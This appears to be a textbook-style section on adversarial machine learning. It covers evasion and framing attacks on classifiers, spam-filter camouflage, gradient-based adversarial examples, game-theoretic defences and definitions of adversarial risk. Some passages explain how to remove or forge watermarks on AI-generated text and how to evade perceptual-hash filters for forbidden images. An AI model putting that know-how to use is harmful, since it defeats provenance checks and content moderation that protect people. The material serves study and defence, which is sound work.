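### One threshold and two attackers

Suppose a gate opens if a face matches a photograph of a member of staff, and alerts a guard if it matches a photograph on a watch list. A match is a similarity above 0.6. An impostor has a similarity of 0.35 to a member of staff, and a watch-listed person has a similarity of 0.85 to their own photograph. Each can shift their score by up to 0.3.

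Both attacks succeed. The impostor can reach 0.65 and open the gate, and the watch-listed person can drop to 0.55 and raise no alarm. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.7, the impostor's 0.65 is no longer enough, but the watch-listed person's attack becomes easier because it needs a shift of only 0.15 instead of 0.25.

No single threshold stops both. If the impostor starts at $s_i$ and the watch-listed person at $s_w$, the gaps to the threshold always add up to the same number:

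$$(\tau - s_i) + (s_w - \tau) = s_w - s_i = 0.85 - 0.35 = 0.5.$$

The operator can divide this 0.5 between the two but can't increase it by moving the threshold. Since each attacker can shift by 0.3, stopping both would take more than 0.6.

Separate thresholds would solve this problem. With 0.7 for staff and 0.5 for the watch list, the impostor stays outside and the watch-listed person triggers the alarm. But the gate also turns away more genuine staff and alerts the guard to more innocent visitors.

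Several participants in the face-paint study reported that they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing one of the optimised patterns. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use strict matching thresholds because letting in the wrong person is such a serious error, and that would make it easier for paint to prevent a match. They didn't measure this, so it is only a plausible guess.

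### Watermarks and image hashes

A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies the source of a text or image, such as a particular AI model. The detector's region is the set of inputs it classifies as watermarked. To remove a watermark, an attacker moves content out of this region while keeping it useful, for example to pass off generated text as human writing. To forge one, an attacker moves content from elsewhere into the region, for example to make it appear that a company's model wrote something offensive.

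In one kind of text watermark, the model favours words from a secret half of the vocabulary, and the detector counts how many of those words appear. An ordinary 200-word text contains about 100 of them. Suppose the detector flags a text with more than 128, and a watermarked text contains 150. An attacker who has the secret list must replace 22 words to remove the mark from this text, or 29 to forge it in an ordinary one.

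Without the list, an attacker can still remove the mark with about 88 random word replacements, because each one lowers the count in the watermarked text by a quarter of a word on average. Random replacements in an ordinary text leave the count at around 100, and the chance that it exceeds 128 is less than 3 in 100,000. Most texts are outside the region, so random changes tend to move a text out of it rather than into it. A forger therefore needs information about the secret list, so secrecy matters more for preventing forgery than for preventing removal.

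Perceptual hashes involve a similar imbalance. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that similar images get similar codes. A platform can catch resized or compressed copies of known forbidden images by comparing the hash of each upload with the hashes of those images. To evade the check, an attacker has to alter a forbidden image until its hash no longer matches. An attacker can also try to produce a collision, which is a match between the hashes of two different images.

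An image filter might use 64-bit hashes and treat two as matching if they differ in at most 10 bits. An exact copy of a forbidden image has the same hash, so an attacker can evade the check by changing at least 11 bits, no matter which. An unrelated image's hash differs in about 32 bits, so to produce a collision the attacker has to correct at least 22 of them without changing the bits that already match. Only about one in 100 million possible hashes matches a given forbidden image.

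A longer list makes collisions easier for an attacker who doesn't mind which entry the image matches. A million forbidden images could cover up to 1% of all possible hashes. At that rate the platform would flag far too many innocent uploads, so it would need a longer hash or a stricter rule. Like the higher threshold at the gate, a stricter rule makes evasion easier.

### Framing an innocent person

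An attacker can also push somebody else's input into a blocked region. The colleague's message about lunch scores 4 in the toy filter. If a rival gets the word "winner" into it, perhaps through a quoted reply, the score rises to 7 and the filter blocks the message. The rival is entering a region, but the allowed set contains only versions that the victim will send without noticing the change.

Dodging can have a similar effect by accident. When a network must label each face with a name from a fixed list, every successful dodge attaches the attacker's face to someone else's name. Sharif and colleagues give this as one reason someone who wants privacy might prefer that the system not detect their face at all. They hid the face from a widely used detector in 19 of 20 photographs, and in all 20 after digitally adding accessories such as a wig and a winter hat.

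Whether deliberate framing violates integrity or availability depends on the definition. Most definitions rule out integrity because the classifier hasn't let anything malicious through. Nowroozi, Dehghantanha and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics*, for example, associate integrity attacks with false negatives. They associate availability attacks with errors of any kind that amount to a denial of service for genuine images. Their subject is detectors of manipulated pictures, where framing would mean getting a genuine photograph flagged as a fake. For the blocked lunch message, the definitions compare as follows:

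| Source and criterion | Integrity violation? | Availability violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: type of error | No, it is a false positive | Yes |
| Nowroozi and colleagues: type of error | No, it is a false positive | Doubtful, since one error hardly denies service |
| Biggio and colleagues: access | No, the rival gains no access | Yes, the colleague loses access |
| Biggio and Roli: normal operation | No, nothing evades detection | Yes, for one user |
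| Vassilev and colleagues: attacker's objective | Yes | Yes, for one user |

Under the broad definition that Vassilev and colleagues use, this attack can be either an integrity or an availability violation. If the definition also requires that the system keep working for others, the attack is an integrity violation, because everyone else's mail still arrives. If the rival does the same to thousands of messages, the filter stops being useful and the attack becomes an availability violation, though there is no natural number of victims at which this change occurs.

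The access-based definition has more trouble when the victim doesn't lose access to anything. Suppose someone forges a company's watermark on an offensive text, or alters a visitor's photograph so that it matches a watch list used only for investigations. The victim may suffer serious harm, but the attacker gains no access and the victim can still use every service, so neither kind of violation has occurred under that definition. Under the definition based on the attacker's objective, both attacks are integrity violations.

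Framing and evasion can also happen in a single picture. If a burglar wears glasses that make a camera system identify him as an innocent employee, the system misses the burglar and wrongly identifies the employee as the person in the picture. The miss is an integrity violation even under the error-based definition, which doesn't separately cover the harm to the employee.

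## The attacker's goal as an optimisation problem

The toy spam message with the words "free", "winner" and "click" has to lose 5 points to pass the filter. Several sets of changes would do this, and some require more from the sender than others. Researchers treat the choice as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker searches the allowed set for the best altered input. For some attackers, the best input is the one that passes while requiring the least from them. For an attacker with a fixed budget, it may be the one that gets furthest past the boundary.

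### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues put a price on every change to a feature and look for the cheapest set of changes that makes the classifier answer "legitimate". They call the result the minimum cost camouflage. Suppose that change $i$ costs $c_i$ and lowers the score by $d_i$, and let $\delta_i$ be 1 if the attacker makes the change and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of $\tau$, the attacker solves

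$$\min_{\delta} \sum_i c_i\,\delta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i d_i\,\delta_i \ge s(x)-\tau, \qquad \delta_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

This is an integer program because the attacker either makes each change or doesn't. If a feature can take several new values, such as a word with several synonyms, each value gets its own $\delta$, and an extra constraint allows at most one of these changes.

In the toy filter, suppose that adding a word costs the spammer 1. Removing a word costs more, because "free", "winner" and "click" do the selling:

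| Change | Cost | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Add "thesis" | 1 | 3 |
| Add "meeting" | 1 | 2 |
| Add "invoice" | 1 | 1 |
| Remove "winner" | 2 | 3 |
| Remove "click" | 3 | 2 |
| Remove "free" | 4 | 4 |

The lowest-cost evasion is to add "thesis" and "meeting", which costs 2 and brings the score to exactly 4. If the owner lowers the threshold to 3, the minimum cost rises to 3, and the spammer can either add all three harmless words or add "thesis" and remove "winner". At a threshold of 2, the minimum cost is 4, and the spammer has to remove "winner" and add "thesis" and one other harmless word. This doubles the spammer's original cost, but the filter then flags 25 of the 64 possible word combinations instead of 12.

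The attacker acts only if the cost is less than the gain, which is the value of a delivered message minus the value of a blocked one. A spammer who gains 3.5 from a delivery will disguise the message when the threshold is 4 or 3 but give up when it is 2. A defender can stop such an attacker by making evasion unprofitable.

The toy problem is small enough to solve by hand, but the number of possible sets of changes doubles with each additional change. Taking the changes in order of points removed per unit of cost doesn't always give the lowest total cost. At a threshold of 3, an attacker following this rule picks "thesis", then "meeting", then the removal of "winner", for a total cost of 4 when 3 is enough. The problem is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

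Dalvi and colleagues get round this by rounding the weights to whole numbers and building up the answer one change at a time. Let $F(i,w)$ be the lowest cost of removing at least $w$ points with only the first $i$ changes on the list. The attacker either skips change $i$ or makes it, so

$$F(i,w)=\min\{F(i-1,w),\; c_i+F(i-1,\,w-d_i)\}.$$

The cost is zero when no points remain to be removed, and infinite when points remain but no changes are left on the list. With only the three harmless words on the list, for example, removing 7 points is impossible. If removing "winner" is added to the list, that change removes 3 points at a cost of 2, and the other 4 points cost another 2, for the total of 4 found above. The amount of computation grows with the number of points times the number of possible changes. In their slowest experiment, finding a disguise took about half a second per email.

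This formulation assumes that the attacker knows every weight and that the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual changes. The second assumption is doubtful for a real advertisement, which may still work without one selling word but not without three.

### The lowest score within a budget

The cheapest disguise stops as soon as it passes. In the toy filter it scores exactly 4, so the owner can block it by lowering the threshold slightly. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, therefore describe an attacker who wants the classifier to be confidently wrong. Let $g(x)$ be the score minus the threshold, so that the classifier flags inputs with a positive $g$. Starting from the original input $x^0$, the attacker solves

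$$\min_x\, g(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max},$$

where $d$ measures how much the attacker has altered the input and $d_{\max}$ is the budget. If $d$ is the total cost of the changes in the toy filter, the solutions are:

| Budget | Lowest score | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Add "thesis" |
| 2 | 4 | Add "thesis" and "meeting" |
| 3 | 3 | Add all three harmless words, or add "thesis" and remove "winner" |
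| 4 | 1 | Add "thesis" and "meeting", remove "winner" |
| 5 | 0 | Add all three harmless words, remove "winner" |

The same table gives the solution to the least-cost problem. For a threshold of 2, the smallest budget that allows evasion is 4, which is the first row with a score of 2 or less.

For a classifier with a curved boundary and many features, Biggio and colleagues search by gradient descent. The gradient of $g$ at a point is the direction in which $g$ rises fastest, so the attacker goes the other way:

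1. Compute the gradient at the current point.
2. Move a small step in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is further than $d_{\max}$ from the original input, move it back to the edge of the permitted region. This is called projection.
4. Repeat until a step brings hardly any improvement.

The method works on any classifier whose score is differentiable. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the vector of weights, which is the same for every input. The attack therefore changes the most heavily weighted feature until it reaches its limit, then moves on to the next.

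On a curved surface, the descent can end in a place where $g$ is still positive but no small step lowers it. It can also wander into a part of feature space that contained no training examples. The training process had no reason to make the score meaningful there, so an attacker working with an estimate of the classifier can't be sure that the real one will agree. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that draws the input towards known legitimate examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

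$$\min_x\; g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}.$$

The function $k$ is large when $x$ is close to $x_i$ and decreases with distance, $h$ sets how quickly it decreases, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to resemblance. They call this the mimicry term. When they altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier mistook it for a 7, the image barely resembled a 7 without the mimicry term, but looked like a mixture of the two digits with it. The term also makes the attack's route less direct, which can require more changes.

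They tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. Each feature was the number of times a certain keyword occurred in the file. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so the attacker could only add keywords, for example by inserting comments. With the detectors set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a flat decision boundary.

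Neural networks appeared much more robust to the attack without the mimicry term, largely because the search method failed. Their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so for most malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps. With the mimicry term, the attack crossed the flat regions and evaded the networks far more often.

### Neural networks and small changes to images

In much of the literature on neural networks, the attacker must keep the distance between the original image and the altered one small. This limit is a proxy for preserving the image's meaning, and it is cruder than a list of permitted edits.

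For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary has a simple formula. The weights $w$ form a vector at right angles to the boundary, so the shortest route is to move along $w$. Moving from $x$ to $x-tw$ lowers the score by $t\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, where $\lVert w\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ is the length of $w$. To lose $s(x)-\tau$ points, the attacker needs $t=(s(x)-\tau)/\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ and so has to travel

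$$t\,\lVert w\rVert_2=\frac{s(x)-\tau}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

For the toy spam message, this distance is $5/\sqrt{43}$, or about 0.76. No real message lies at that point, because it would need fractions of words. The two-word disguise is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, away. Pixel values can change by small amounts, so the formula describes images better than emails.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that a support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. This helps it classify new inputs that resemble the training data, but that distance may still be too small to stop an attacker. The linear support vector machine in the PDF experiment was easy to evade.

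The result also depends on how one measures distance. If the attacker may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the score can fall by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. The toy message then reaches the boundary at $\varepsilon=5/15=1/3$. With 600 features instead of six and the same average $|w_i|$, the sum would be 1,500, and an $\varepsilon$ of $1/300$ would remove the same 5 points. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this argument to explain why images are so easy to attack. Many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

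Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the attack on deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The problem is a close relative of minimum cost camouflage. For an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker looks for the smallest change $r$ that produces a chosen class $t$:

$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=t,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^n.$$

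The constraint $f(x+r)=t$ is either met or not, and gives no hint of which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the network's loss for class $t$, a smooth penalty that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in that class. They then minimised

$$c\,\lVert r\rVert_2+\mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,t),$$

and searched for a value of $c$ that gave a small change and still produced class $t$. The result shows that a change of that size is enough, but a smaller one may exist.

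Projected gradient descent fixes the budget instead. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start at a random point near the image and repeatedly increase the loss for the true class $y$:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(x^k,y)\big).$$

Here $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has moved past the limit to the limit. If the budget is 8 brightness levels and a pixel starts at 100, it stays between 92 and 108. Biggio and colleagues used essentially the same steps, but with an added mimicry term. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class lowers the loss for that class instead.

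Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to small changes but replaced the penalty. A network converts its class scores $Z_i$ into probabilities. When it is almost certain of an answer, the probabilities hardly move, and a loss based on them can have a gradient too small to be of use. Carlini and Wagner worked with the scores themselves:

$$\min_{r}\;\lVert r\rVert_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x+r)-Z_t(x+r),\;-\kappa\Big).$$

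If the leading class scores 9 and the target class scores 4, the penalty before multiplying by $c$ is 5. It falls to 0 when the two scores are equal. With $\kappa=0$, the penalty can't fall any further, so the attack tends to stop at the boundary. With $\kappa=2$, the attack continues until the target class leads by 2. The attacker can therefore use $\kappa$ to choose between a change that barely succeeds and a larger one that produces a more confident misclassification.

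### A filter that expects the disguise

Dalvi and colleagues also asked how a spam filter should respond to an attacker who uses minimum cost camouflage. Their filter still compares how likely a message is under spam and under legitimate mail, but it accounts for what spammers do to their messages before sending them. Let $A(x)$ be the message that a spammer sends after writing $x$. The probability of receiving $x'$ from a spammer is then the total probability of all the originals that lead to it:

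$$P_A(x'\mid +)=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid +).$$

The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same, because its senders have no reason to disguise it.

A message with the words "free", "winner", "click", "meeting" and "thesis" scores 4 on the toy filter, so the ordinary filter delivers it. A spammer could have written it this way from the start, or could have added "thesis", "meeting" or both. Suppose that "thesis" occurs in 1% of original spam and "meeting" in 2%, independently of the other words. For every original with both words, there are 49 that lack only "meeting", 99 that lack only "thesis", and 4,851 that lack both. If the senders all use the easiest disguise, which is to add the missing words, the message is 5,000 times as common in spam as the ordinary filter estimates. If the scores are natural logarithms of odds, a filter that accounts for the disguise adds $\ln 5000\approx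 8.5$ points, which raises the score to about 12.5, and blocks the message.

A real filter would take too long to list every possible original. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if $x'$ is the lowest-cost disguise for some spam, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for a message in which the spammer has already made some of the same changes. The filter can therefore look for originals that are one change away and add up their probabilities. This gives a lower bound on the total, which worked well in practice. In the toy example, counting the message itself and the two originals that lack one word already gives a score of about 9.

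They tested this filter on the same 481 spam messages from the linguistics mailing list, in a collection called Ling-Spam. The simulated spammer gained 20 from each delivery. Adding or replacing a word cost 1 in two of the tests, and each added character cost 0.1 in another. With a penalty of 10 for flagging legitimate mail, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

| Spammer's options | Naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
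|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words with up to 200 characters in total | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The aware filter undid almost all of the damage from added words, but only part of the damage from synonyms. When the penalty rose to 1,000, it missed 229 of the messages with synonyms.

It also flagged fewer legitimate messages: none in the tests with added words and one in the test with synonyms, compared with two for naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues explain that spammers in this model rarely send a message unaltered. The filter can therefore treat an email that looks like blatant spam as probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it.

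This inference is risky. In the toy filter, a spammer who gains more than 2 from a delivery never sends "free", "winner" and "click" without additions. The formula therefore gives zero probability to receiving that message from a spammer, so the aware filter delivers it. A spammer who is too lazy to disguise an advertisement, or whose disguises cost more than the filter's settings allow for, would get the most obvious spam through. The experiment couldn't reveal this weakness, because every simulated spammer had exactly the costs and gains built into the filter. The spammers also chose their disguises to evade ordinary naive Bayes, not the aware filter, so the results don't show how well the aware filter resists an attacker who knows about it.

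### Why the two sides don't settle down

An attacker who learns of the new filter can look for a new disguise, and the owner can respond again. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies at which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists in a simple version of the game, where turning one message into another either costs one unit or is impossible. In general, finding an equilibrium takes far too much computation. Even the toy filter's 64 word combinations allow $2^{64}$ different classifiers, or about 18 billion billion.

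They simulated repeated play instead. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's classifications and chose the best disguise against that model. The filter's owner then built an aware filter that accounted for this disguise. The aware filter did much better than naive Bayes in every round, but its performance alternated between two values.

The cause was the supply of harmless words. Suppose spammers add "thesis" in one round because it is rare in spam. The filter catches many of these messages, and the next model, trained on the filter's classifications, learns that "thesis" is common in spam. Spammers switch to other words, so the model after that treats "thesis" as harmless again, and spammers go back to using it. Each side responds sensibly to the other's last move, but the responses repeat in a cycle.

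A defender can try to break such a pattern by being unpredictable. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, study a defender who has two classifiers and picks one at random for each input. The attacker tries to copy the defender's behaviour from past answers. If the classifiers disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs and the defender uses the less accurate one with probability $p$, the best copy is wrong on a share $\Delta\min(p,1-p)$. An even split therefore maximises the copy's error, but it also uses the less accurate classifier half the time.

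One might expect the best choice of $p$ to be a compromise that shifts gradually as one classifier gets better. In their basic model, it is almost always either $1/2$ or 0. Let $\beta$ be the weight the defender gives to confusing the attacker, and let the error rates be $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, with $\varepsilon_1\ge\varepsilon_2$. As $p$ rises from 0 to $1/2$, the defender's payoff changes at a constant rate of

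$$\beta\Delta-(1-\beta)(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2),$$

so the best value lies at one end of the range. With error rates of 5% and 2%, disagreement on 6% of inputs and equal weights, the rate is positive and the defender should toss a coin. In models that include the attack itself, Vorobeychik and Li found that the defender should randomise evenly when attacks are highly targeted, but should usually just use the better classifier when they are indiscriminate.

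### When neither side knows the other's payoffs

Building the aware filter requires knowing what a delivered message is worth to a spammer and what each change costs. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that the two sides are unlikely to know each other's payoffs, but thought that each could probably make a rough guess. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, consider it unrealistic to assume such knowledge in security, where the parties have good reason to hide this information. A wrong guess can matter a lot, as the toy filter that delivers undisguised spam shows.

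One reply is to change the order of play. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it and responds. This suits classifiers, since an evasion attack comes after the classifier is in place. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, have the defender choose the parameters $w$ that minimise the total loss after the attackers' response:

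$$\min_w \sum_{\text{legitimate } i}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),-\big)+\sum_{\text{malicious } i}\ell\big(f_w(O(w,x_i)),+\big)+\text{a penalty on large weights}.$$

Here $f_w$ is the classifier's score, $\ell$ measures how wrong that score is, and $O(w,x_i)$ is the input that the attacker sends instead of $x_i$. Each malicious training example represents an attacker who would send that input if there were no classifier. $O$ can model an attacker who chooses the lowest-cost evasion but keeps the original input if that evasion exceeds their budget, or one who balances a low score against a low cost.

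In the Stackelberg model, the attackers need to know only the classifier, not the defender's payoffs. But the defender still has to know how the attackers will respond, which Li and Vorobeychik state as an assumption, so the objection still applies to the defender.

Li and Vorobeychik's exact method works only for dozens of features, so they also propose a simpler one that can handle thousands. It trains a classifier, computes the attackers' responses, adds these to the training data as malicious examples, and repeats until no new ones appear, usually after 5 to 20 rounds. If $O$ describes the attackers correctly, the final training loss is an upper bound on the loss they can cause on the training data. Li and Vorobeychik report that the method remained fairly robust in several tests where the attackers did not behave as $O$ describes.

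The defender can avoid estimating the attacker's gain by assuming that the attacker wants to maximise the defender's loss. Madry and colleagues make this assumption when they train neural networks against the most harmful change to each input that they can find within a fixed distance. Li and Vorobeychik consider such models overly conservative. A spammer wants to sell something, and the most profitable way to alter a message need not be the one that most increases the defender's loss. The defender also still has to choose how far the attacker can change an input.

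Naveiro and colleagues keep the attacker's own goals but treat them as uncertain. In their approach, adversarial risk analysis, the defender describes the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs by probability distributions. A computer draws many possible attackers from these distributions and works out what each would do. The share of them that would turn $x$ into $x'$ gives an estimate of $P(x\to x')$, and the filter uses

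$$P_A(x'\mid +)=\sum_x P(x\to x')\,P(x\mid +).$$

The formula of Dalvi and colleagues is the special case in which each $P(x\to x')$ is either 0 or 1.

This fixes the weakness in the toy filter. Suppose the owner thinks a spammer's gain is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 5. A disguise with a cost of 2 is then worthwhile for the 60% of spammers whose gain exceeds 2, and the other 40% send "free", "winner" and "click" as they are. The undisguised message's score falls only from 9 to about 8.1, so the filter still blocks it. The disguised message scores about 12.0 instead of 12.5.

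The hardest quantity to estimate is the attacker's belief about whether a message will pass the filter. It depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender believes about the attacker, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using a neutral distribution there.

They tested a faster, approximate version on three collections of mail, with a simulated spammer who could add up to two words:

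| Collection | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the new filter | Legitimate mail flagged by naive Bayes | Legitimate mail flagged by the new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 60.1% | 18.7% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| Enron | 100% | 30.5% | 28.3% | 13.2% |
| Ling-Spam | 100% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

A separate test with one added word compared the full version, which allows for uncertainty about the attacker's beliefs, with a filter that treated those beliefs as known exactly. The two performed about equally well when the assumed beliefs were nearly right, but the full version gained an advantage as the attacker's real beliefs moved further from them. When the attacker behaved as expected, however, allowing for too much uncertainty made the filter less accurate.

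These tests provide less evidence about unknown payoffs. In the main example, the attacker's true gain from a delivered message was 5, and the defender's estimate had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. The true cost of adding a word was 0.5, and the defender assumed a value between 0.4 and 0.6. The robustness test varied the attacker's beliefs about the filter but not these payoffs, so it doesn't show what happens when the defender is badly wrong about what a spammer earns.

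## Which changes the attacker may make

The simulated spammers could add 20 words in one experiment and only two in another, because the researchers chose those limits. A real spammer can do anything that leaves a working advertisement. Written out with the true class $c(x)$ of an input, the allowed set is

$$S(x)=\{x' : \text{the attacker can make } x' \text{ from } x,\;\; c(x')=c(x),\;\; x' \text{ still serves the attacker}\}.$$

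The true class has to stay the same because otherwise the classifier's new answer may be right. If an uploader blurs a forbidden picture until nobody can tell what it shows, the filter makes no mistake by accepting it.

Keeping the true class and keeping the input useful are the hardest conditions in the threat model to formalise. Checking $c(x')=c(x)$ automatically for every possible alteration would require a program that always returns the true class, and such a program could itself serve as the classifier. Researchers therefore substitute conditions they can compute.

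### Norm bounds

For images, the usual replacement is a limit on the size of the change $r=x'-x$. Three measures of size are common:

| Measure | Definition | Size of $r=(3,-4,0)$ | What a limit permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | Number of features that change | 2 | Any change to a few features |
| $L_2$ | $\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$ | 5 | Large changes to a few features or small ones to many |
| $L_\infty$ | Largest change to any one feature | 4 | A small change to every feature |

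The inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ form a norm ball, and the attacker may choose any of them. The ball's shape depends on how distance is measured. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Under an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3, an attacker can change every pixel by 0.3, which is an $L_2$ distance of 8.4. Under an $L_0$ limit of 25, the attacker can turn 25 pixels from black to white, which is a smaller $L_2$ distance of 5 but a larger $L_\infty$ distance of 1.

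A norm bound can be wrong in both directions as a proxy for what a person would see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but is a large change in any of these norms for most images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows the opposite error with a photograph of a goldfinch. A change with an $L_2$ size of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

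A distance measure good enough to solve the problem would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true classes if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a classifier could label every input correctly by assigning it the class of the nearest example.

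### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn input $x$ has some altered version $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ that counts as a successful attack. Researchers disagree about what counts. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions, which compare the classifier's answer $h(x')$ with different things:

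- **Error region:** $h(x')\ne c(x')$. The classifier is wrong about the altered input.
- **Prediction change:** $h(x')\ne h(x)$. The classifier's answer changes.
- **Corrupted instance:** $h(x')\ne c(x)$. The classifier's answer differs from the true class of the original.

A small example separates them. Suppose a courier forbids parcels of 5 kg or more, but the alarm on its scale goes off only at 7 kg or more. Ten parcels weigh 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 kg, and an attacker can add or remove 1 kg. Only four of the parcels count under any of the definitions:

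| Parcel | True class | Scale | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | Allowed | Passes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 kg | Forbidden | Passes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 kg | Forbidden | Passes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 kg | Forbidden | Alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk over all ten | | | 40% | 20% | 30% |

The 6 kg parcel counts under the prediction-change definition because adding 1 kg sets off the alarm, even though this corrects the scale's mistake. The 4 kg parcel counts only under the error-region definition, because adding 1 kg makes it forbidden but does not set off the alarm.

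If the courier resets the alarm to 5 kg, the scale is always right and the error-region risk falls to zero. The other two risks are both 20%, because the attacker can still turn a 5 kg parcel into a 4 kg one that passes, or a 4 kg parcel into a 5 kg one that sets off the alarm. The scale classifies both altered parcels correctly, since their true class has changed too.

Diochnos and colleagues found much larger gaps in a simple learning problem. Each input consisted of 100 random on/off switches, and the true answer was "yes" if every switch in a certain group was on. With a group of 20, about one input in a million is a "yes". The learning algorithm almost never saw one among its 7,232 training examples, so it kept its initial rule that all 100 switches must be on. This rule was wrong on fewer than one input in 10,000. An attacker could make it wrong by turning on the roughly 10 switches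 in the group that were off, since the true answer then became "yes" while the rule still gave "no". Changing the rule's answer took about 50 switches on average, so the rule looks very robust if only changes in its answer are counted.

They recommend the error-region definition for this reason. Experiments rarely use it directly, because someone would have to label every altered input. The attack of Madry and colleagues, for example, uses the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the classifier's answer on the altered image with the label of the original.

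All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original and the alteration doesn't affect the true class. In the first version of the parcel example, this leaves only the 7 kg parcel, which gets through after losing 1 kg. The attack success rate is measured on correctly classified inputs, so it meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on whether the experimenter has chosen a suitable allowed set.

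### Small changes that alter the true class

The 4 kg parcel that becomes forbidden without setting off the alarm is what Tramèr and colleagues call an invariance adversarial example. A small change alters its true class but not the classifier's output. In the more familiar sensitivity adversarial example, the output changes but the true class doesn't. Invariance examples can also matter for security. If a fraudster changes a few digits of the account number on a genuine invoice, the message becomes fraudulent, but a filter that ignores digits gives it the same score.

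Defending against sensitivity examples can create invariance examples. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input of another class. Unless the distance is aligned with the true classes, some inputs further than $\varepsilon^*$ from $x$ still belong to its class. A classifier trained to give the same answer everywhere within $\varepsilon^*$ may still be wrong about those inputs, but if it is trained to give the same answer beyond $\varepsilon^*$, it is wrong about the nearest input of the other class. For example, a classifier that ignores every change of size 19 to the goldfinch photograph also ignores the pineapple.

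Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For each image, their program searched for the closest digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within a limit. They also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label that differed from the original one:

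| Limit | Method | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, about 26 pixels on average in successful attacks | Program | 55% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

An $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 was a standard setting for testing defences on MNIST, so these tests had been treating some images as the original digit when people saw a different one. When people gave a new label to an altered image within that limit, an undefended network gave the same label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never did. These percentages come from few images, but every defended network in the comparison matched people's labels less often than the undefended one.

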